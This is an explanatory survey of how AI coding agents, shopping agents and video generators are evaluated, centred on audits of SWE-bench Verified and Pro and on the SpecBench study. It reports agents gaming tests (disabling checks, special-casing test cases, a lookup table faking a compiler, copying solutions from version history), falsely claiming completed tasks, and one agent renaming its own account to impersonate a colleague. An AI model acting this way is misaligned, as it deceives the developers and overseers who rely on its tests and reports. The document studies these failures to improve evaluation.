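# Evaluating AI coding agents, shopping agents and video generators

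## How chat models are tested, and what changes for agents and video

AI evaluation means giving an AI system chosen inputs and scoring its outputs. Evaluators developed most of their methods around chat models, which answer written messages with written replies. These methods are less suited to coding agents, shopping agents and video generators. A coding agent reads and changes software, a shopping agent searches online shops and can pay for what it finds, and a video generator turns a written description into footage. To judge these systems, evaluators have to look at changed files, completed payments or footage.

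### Four ways to test a chat model

The most common test is a list of questions with known answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, a typical benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that each have one right answer. A program counts how many of the model's answers match the stored ones, a method called exact matching. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used only exact matching. The method takes little work, and two people who score the same answers will get the same count.

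The count may lack validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Using old exam questions also risks contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory.

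Many requests to a chat model have no single right answer. Nobody can check a condolence letter against a key, so evaluators ask people which of two letters they prefer. The best-known site for this is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes. The names appear only afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ* a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the models were anonymous at the time. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the site, turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. Each model has a strength score *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B is

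P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with an equal score, and about a 73% chance if it leads by one point. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this works only if match-ups are chosen without bias and there are enough of them to link every model to every other, directly or through other models. Votes also record which answer readers liked, even if it was false.

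Votes take time to collect, so evaluators often have another model, called a model judge, make the comparison, usually using written criteria. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used model judges for at least part of the score and 13.0% used human ratings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The judges also favour replies in certain positions and of certain lengths, so a grade can change even if the content stays the same.

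Safety tests of chat models often count refusals. The tester sends a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help making a poison, and reports the share that the model declines. A careful tester also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set. Counting refusals makes sense when a system can only produce text. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) argues that once a system can act, its surface outputs are no longer enough to determine whether it is safe. For example, a coding agent could write polite messages throughout a task and still delete the wrong folder.

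### From a reply to a trajectory

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a payment form. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, notes that other definitions tend to stress autonomy, goals and long, complex tasks. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), turns that text into action. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the harness assembles a prompt from the task, the list of tools and the record of the run so far. It then reads the model's output, passes on any tool calls, handles errors, compresses the record as it grows, and stops the run after some number of steps.

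The full record of an agent's steps is its trajectory. The grader, which may be a program, a person or a model judge, decides whether the attempt succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In *Agents of Chaos*, an exercise in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, several agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports.

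Testing agents on a live shop or a company's working software would be too risky, so evaluators usually run them in a sandbox, a closed computer environment. Sandboxes are fiddly to build because each run has to start clean and the agent must not have access to the answers. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier runs. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, correct answers remained in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

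That example comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which divides validity for agents into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt solved the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that task validity failed in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service that includes requests an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned an empty response passed those tasks, even though it had looked up nothing and knew none of the ticket rules.

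### A bug, a pair of shoes and a glass of water

Suppose one person asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a booking program that shifts dates by a day. Another asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for under €100. A third asks a video generator for a ten-second clip of someone pouring water into a glass.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises what a grader needs to know by defining a task as S = (G, I, 𝒜, B), where G is the condition that must hold at the end, I is the set of things that must stay true, 𝒜 is the set of authorised actions and B is the budget. An agent completes the task if G holds in the final state. It completes the task within policy if it also takes only actions in 𝒜 and keeps everything in I true. The notation is for agents, but most of it also applies to video.

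For the bug, the usual grader is a set of hidden tests, which are programs that check the code without the agent seeing them. Some tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. A bug can have several good repairs, and tests built around one programmer's solution can reject the others. This is a recurring complaint about the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

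The shoe order looks easier to check, since a program can read the shop's database and confirm the size, the price and that the order was placed. But the buyer may run on muddy trails and never have mentioned it. Benchmarks such as EComAgentBench try to capture this hidden intent, the preferences a shopper has but does not state.

A video of water being poured from a jug into a glass can't be checked against a single correct answer, because many different clips would satisfy the request equally well. A person or a model judge has to watch whether the stream leaves the jug, whether the water rises in the glass as it falls in the jug, and whether the glass keeps its shape. A clip can look good and still fail all of these checks, so video benchmarks such as VBench and PhyGround need separate measures for looks and for physics.

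G covers only the outcome, not side effects, which are changes nobody asked for. The coding agent might fix the dates but break the invoices, or the shopping agent might buy the right shoes but also start a paid membership. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise graders that compare states to check the irrelevant parts of the environment as well as the relevant ones. In a clip, the nearest equivalent is unrequested content, such as a real company's logo on the glass.

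Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get the location of some code from a colleague, Alex Turner, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A grader that checked only whether the server was running would record an ordinary failure and miss the renamed account, which the agent never restored.

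An administrator might have asked the agent to rename an account, so a grader also needs to know what permission the agent had, and often has to read the trajectory to find out whether the agent kept to it. "Find me some shoes" does not authorise a purchase. A request to repair the date code probably covers edits to that file but not deleting a colleague's. Arena's *Product Changelog* for October 2026 announced an index that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in real agent sessions. The failures Arena reports include deleting files without permission and claiming checks that the agent never performed. With video, permission may have to come from someone other than the user, such as a real neighbour whose face appears on the person pouring the water.

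A satisfied user can easily overlook other people affected, such as the neighbour, the travellers whose bookings pass through the repaired program, the spouse who shares the credit card, and a viewer who takes the clip for a recording of a real event. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) built a joint test around one such harm, data leaks. The test has 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and office work, with no attacker present, and the institutes checked whether agents carried them out safely as well as correctly. An agent that pastes one customer's address into its reply to another may still answer the question correctly, and the second customer's rating of the reply would not reveal the harm.

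### What the score belongs to

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coding agent's score should be attributed to the model, harness and environment together, though published results usually name only the model. A change to any of the three can move the score by as much as the gap between neighbouring generations of models. Some harnesses suit the habits a model picked up in training better than others do. The score also depends on how much computation the model may spend on each answer. If a sandbox has too little memory, several runs can fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability.

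Changing the harness can affect some models' scores more than others'. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a trial in which changing only the harness setting changed the order of three models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks were across different harnesses. The figure ranged from 0.15 on one set of web tasks to 0.85 on another benchmark, where higher means more similar. These estimates are rough, and the one for the web tasks could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.58. Even so, a ranking from a single harness is weak evidence about which model is better.

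The remedy depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a finished coding product can test the product and its harness together. A researcher comparing models should run each one in several harnesses, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, and report how much the conclusions change. Arena dropped paired votes for its agent ranking. It instead assigns agent components at random across user sessions and estimates what each one contributes, much as a drug trial compares treatments. At launch it ranked only the main model in each agent, leaving the other components for later.

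Video generators, too, reach most users inside a product that may rewrite the request before the model receives it or block the finished clip. Testing the model alone can therefore produce different results from testing the product.

### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate the number of steps at which the chance that every step succeeds falls to a chosen level *s*. That number is H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), rounded up. The last column below uses *s* = 50%.

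| Success per step | 10 steps all succeed | 100 steps all succeed | Steps until the chance falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely register on a test of single answers, yet it makes the flawless run ten times as long.

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every step carries the same risk, that steps do not affect one another, and that one error ruins the task. Real agents often notice and repair their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, mostly with models from 2025, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised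 the problem at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. An agent that recovers from an error may still fail the task, but these recoveries show that one error does not always ruin it.

An early error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, although recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The risk of failure may also change during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but dropped the idea in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as a task proceeds. Two curves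 fit the data about equally well, but the resulting estimates of how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much repair could matter. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do. The rates are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

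Repair is limited by what the agent has already done. An engineer can reset a test database but can't unsend a message. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. A shopping agent that recovers from a crash this way may buy the same shoes twice and still report success.

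## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: coding tests that grade wrongly

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests coding agents on real software bugs. The first version, released in 2023, had 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Its two best-known successors are SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of 500 tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies routinely quoted scores on one of these two when they released a model. Audits in 2026 found that both contain many tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, and that Pro also has tests that accept incomplete ones.

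### How a bug report becomes a task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that often contains a repair and new tests for it. Once the project's maintainers accept the change, the benchmark's builders can use the repair as the reference patch, the human-written solution to the task, and the tests for grading.

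OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two kinds of hidden test that every task needs. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the bug is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, check whether anything else broke. If the bug is that a booking program shifts dates by a day, a fail-to-pass test might enter 3 March and check that the program stores 3 March. A pass-to-pass test might check that the invoices still add up.

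The agent receives only the issue text and the code from before the repair. The task counts as unsolved if even one test of either kind fails.

Tests that programmers write to check their own fixes can be very specific. One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, began when a user noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. In the discussion, the project's programmers decided to retire the setting and agreed on the wording of a warning about it. The test requires that exact wording, which an agent that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing.

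### Screening the tasks by hand

To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Each task went to three developers, who rated it from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with some overlap, and the screening removed 68.3% of tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

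GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The new set has a larger share of easier tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which is what we'd expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

Most of the remaining tasks were small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the developers had expected 39% of the fixes to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django.

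In their review, Brand and Denain also estimated how many bad tasks had survived the screening. Five leading agents had all failed the same 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved, the figure is about 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%.

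### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8% they were too wide, checking for behaviour missing from the description. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

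The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool for drawing diagrams of how a program is organised. A user filed an issue because the diagrams left out type hints, the notes that mark a value as text, a number and so on. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name at the top. The name does not appear in the issue, so an agent may repair the diagrams correctly without creating a function called that. Python then stops with an import error before running any test in the file.

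The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. SymPy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, zero is a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The pull request that added the missing zero also fixed two other issues with the same function. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent is given only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

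The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that OpenAI had picked because o3 struggled with them, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's range, probably partly because the two groups chose tasks differently. Brand and Denain began with tasks that all five agents had failed, while OpenAI included tasks that o3 solved on some of its 64 attempts. Those tasks can still be faulty, because an agent can pass a test that requires an arbitrary function name if it happens to pick the same name. Reviewers can also disagree about how much an agent should be able to infer from the surrounding code.

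Even 82 may be too low, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Tasks with overly lenient tests would tend to be in that group, because o3 would pass them every time. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

### What the models remembered

The same audit found contamination. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the guess that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. The model had apparently been trained on the project's later release notes, which supplied the detail missing from the task.

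To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, reference patch and tests, then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce them, changing its approach as it went. After every turn, a model judge rated how much task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its own questions, so another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published.

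Each of the three models could reproduce some of the material:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one Django issue and returned the reference patch, including a new check for a missing username or password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file and method that a patch to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment there word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number. It produced details of the description and the exact change to a rule that had let usernames end in an invisible line break.

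These are examples, and OpenAI did not say what share of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model that recites a patch when questioned also may not rely on it when working on the task. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that models do rely on memory, because the model recalled the name during an ordinary attempt. It also shows how contamination and faulty tests combine, since remembering a function's name helps little on a fair test but can decide whether a model passes a narrow one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

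### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent several of these problems with *SWE-Bench Pro*. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Of these, 731 are public and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. Scale AI is holding the other 858 in reserve so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The team left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference patch has 107 lines across four files.

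To reduce contamination, the team took its public and reserve tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The team hoped AI companies would keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. To prevent unfair tests, staff rewrote each description, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests relied on. A list like that would have made pylint-4551 a fair task.

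At the launch in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks, according to Scale AI. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%. Better models explain only part of that rise. Scale AI acknowledged that its early settings had limited models' performance, and announced new runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. GPT-5 scores 41.8% in a later table by Deng and colleagues.

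The first doubts about the grading came from Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. In May 2026 it ran ten agent setups on 30 Pro tasks and had a model judge each solution independently. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests had rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The sample was small, and Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result.

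OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use Pro, less than five months after giving it.

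Some tests were again too strict or checked for things missing from the description, despite the added requirements. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, where the description specified one space and the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI also found tests that covered too little of the requested change, so an incomplete repair could pass.

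### How a score can exceed its ceiling

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and no answer could pass them, a perfect agent would score 70%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the top score, 80.3%, for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also scored 95.5% on Verified, which is above the limit that OpenAI's February audit would imply.

| Benchmark and review | Tasks judged faulty | Highest possible score if no answer could pass them | Claude Mythos 5 |
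|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, engineers' review of 138 tasks | 16.4% | 83.6% | 95.5% |
| Pro, review by agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| Pro, review by engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 80.3% |

Mythos 5 passed about 587 tasks on Pro (80.3%), but only about 512 (70%) are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 75 or so of the roughly 219 broken tasks, which shows that some broken tasks can still be passed.

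Lenient tests explain part of the excess, because an agent can pass a broken task with an incomplete repair, but too few tasks have such tests to explain all of it. Weak test coverage was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling from 65.9% to 75.3%, still five points below the score. The same adjustment to the agents' review gives a ceiling of 76.7%.

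Agents must therefore have passed some of the strict tests. An agent can guess the expected name or format, particularly if it follows the project's conventions. It can also remember the original repair. However, OpenAI found much less contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. Some agents looked up the answer. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in June because models were copying solutions from the projects' version history. The reviewers may also have marked some sound tasks as flawed. OpenAI did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

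Raw scores are hard to interpret because a careful agent loses points for following a misleading description, while a less careful one gains points for an incomplete fix. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests.

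### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI released a repaired version of the public set on 22 September 2026, according to the software vendor Morph. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team from the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, aimed for outcome validity, which here means that the tests pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and no others. After automated checks and an earlier round of repairs, they used two methods to find tasks that still didn't meet this standard.

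In one check, an agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running any code, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. In the other, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judge decided whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. Running the agents turned up 39 tasks that appeared faulty and that the comparison had missed. Some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

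Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags and making repairs. Each instruction had to state every behaviour the hidden tests checked, without revealing how the reference patch achieved it. The engineers never altered a test to match an instruction. When the tests themselves were faulty, they usually discarded the task.

One repaired task involved vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software. The program had to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder name for any application whose name it couldn't read. Agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed the ".app" ending. The new instruction requires removing the ending. None of the agent setups had solved the old version, and all five systems in a follow-up comparison solved the new one.

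Every edited instruction also had to pass a blind test. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check on whether the instruction contains enough information, but it shows less about whether the hidden tests would accept a very different solution, since each instruction gets only one new attempt.

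The team counted each task once, under the fault that its main edit addressed:

| Fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instruction leaves out | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction and tests contradict each other | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Mostly too high | 1 | 33 |
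| Grading program or environment is faulty | Mostly too low | 228 | 19 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

In one discarded task with very weak tests, the agent had to build a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so one that never stored or returned anything would pass.

The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 30% partly because it includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that now runs the relevant tests instead of the project's entire collection. The rows for faults in the instructions or tests add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits may not have identified the same tasks.

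With its clearer instructions, V2 no longer tests whether an agent can work out what a vague request means, even though real requests are often vague. Deng and colleagues had already noted that running Pro without the added requirements might be interesting for this reason.

### What a nearly solved benchmark is good for

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness scored 99.4%, failing four. Dan and colleagues ran the agents without open internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so these scores are not directly comparable with scores on the old version. Each task could be solved by at least one leading system.

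At this level, small differences between the top models mean very little. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, two tasks behind Opus 5, a gap that chance could easily produce. Differences lower down are more useful, for example to a company that wants a cheaper model. Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model, scored 87.2%. Engineers can also use the benchmark to check a new version of a coding product. If it fails a task that every recent system solves, they should find out why.

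A Hard split of 51 tasks allows finer comparisons. It began as 54 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and engineers removed three after a review. Scores on the split range from 52.9% for Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equal on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. Each hard task is worth about two percentage points, so even this split is too coarse to rank the top four systems. Low scores are also partly a result of selecting tasks that models had failed.

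A reliable set of tasks also makes it easier to study the harness. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't have this time limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
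| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made little difference to the scores of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but Inkling lost up to 7.5 points with Pi. These effects are small compared with earlier ones. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the harness. Stronger models may depend less on their tools. But V2 could also be too easy to show differences that would appear on harder tasks, since a model that already solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve.

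For one of the three models, Kimi K3, token use varied more between harnesses than accuracy did. It used 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for each task it solved with Pi, and twice as many with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task regardless of harness. For all three models, the odds of success were roughly twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit. Failed runs typically produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, so the agents mostly failed after long attempts, not because they gave up early.

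Even after the repairs, a model without internet access may still remember a patch from its training, because the public projects and their fixes are older than the models. Scores on private code offer a partial check. Morph reported in October that Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, had scored 61.5% on Scale AI's public leaderboard for the original Pro and 51.5% on the start-ups' private tasks. Memory or harder private code could explain the ten-point gap.

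Another approach is to write new tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes that DeepSWE's engineers wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch to avoid contamination. OpenAI asked for benchmarks of this kind when it withdrew support for Pro. New tests can also be designed to accept more than one good fix. Project maintainers wrote FrontierCode's tasks based on real pull requests, and the benchmark combines tests with written quality criteria. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, which scored 80% on the original Pro, met all the essential requirements on only 48.8% of FrontierCode's main set.

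## SpecBench and SWE-Bench Pro V2: passing without solving the task

Even when a coding test is fair, an agent can sometimes pass it without completing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term comes from training, where a model earns a reward for each pass and can learn any trick that produces one. Unlike a chat model taking an exam, which can only write an answer, a coding agent has a terminal and sometimes a web connection. It can look up the published solution, fit its code to the checks it can see, or alter what the grader reads.

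Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published examples of cheating from the centre's test logs in December 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases. In one of these, the bug caused an internal check to fail, and the agent disabled the check. Several models also edited the test files, but this didn't help them because the grader restores those files before scoring. Cheating succeeded in about 0.3% of runs on this benchmark, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Studies of later models have found much higher rates.

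### SpecBench: visible tests and held-out tests

People who let an agent write tens of thousands of lines of code can't read all of it, so they rely on tests, which the agent can usually see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading those tests can be. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a complete program from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

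The agent can run a set of visible "validation" tests as often as it likes. Most of these check one feature at a time. A second set, which the agent never sees, combines the features as a real user would. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Suppose three agents each build a booking program, and the task has 20 visible tests and 50 held-out ones.

| Agent | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
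|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (100%) | 45 (90%) | 10 points |
| B | 20 (100%) | 20 (40%) | 60 points |
| C | 10 (50%) | 20 (40%) | 10 points |

B's program is no better than C's on the held-out tests, but its visible score makes it look finished. A and C have the same gap although A's program is far better, so the gap is hard to interpret without the held-out score. On SpecBench's C compiler task, some programs that didn't work at all had a gap of zero.

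Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked each agent to improve its work, using one of three strategies for choosing which draft to build on. In most settings the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under every strategy. Codex's held-out scores were best with AIDE, a strategy that explores several branches of drafts, but OpenCode's gap was largest with AIDE. Models with better scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, though no model eliminated the gap.

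The gap also grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide easily into parts.

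The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex instead wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned its stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program discarded it because the table had a higher visible score.

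Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made the features work together. One SQL database passed every visible test, including those for joining tables and for grouping results, but only 35% of the held-out tests, because it couldn't group results by a column from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they acknowledge that it wasn't deliberate. Most of these cases would be better described as unfinished work that looks finished, although the result is equally bad for a developer relying on the visible tests.

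Another experiment suggests that part of the gap between visible and held-out scores does not come from fitting code to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench's tests on a C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, though it was developed against neither set. It failed mostly by accepting invalid programs, which its own test suite had never checked for.

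Better visible tests didn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the average gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25. More attempts didn't reliably help either. In an earlier study of code for graphics chips, the same team found that 73.8% of optimisations sped up the isolated piece of code the agent was timing but not the full training job it belonged to.

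Zhao and colleagues note that the held-out tests are also finite, so a small gap doesn't prove a program is correct. They caution that 30 tasks and a few agents may not represent larger, real projects.

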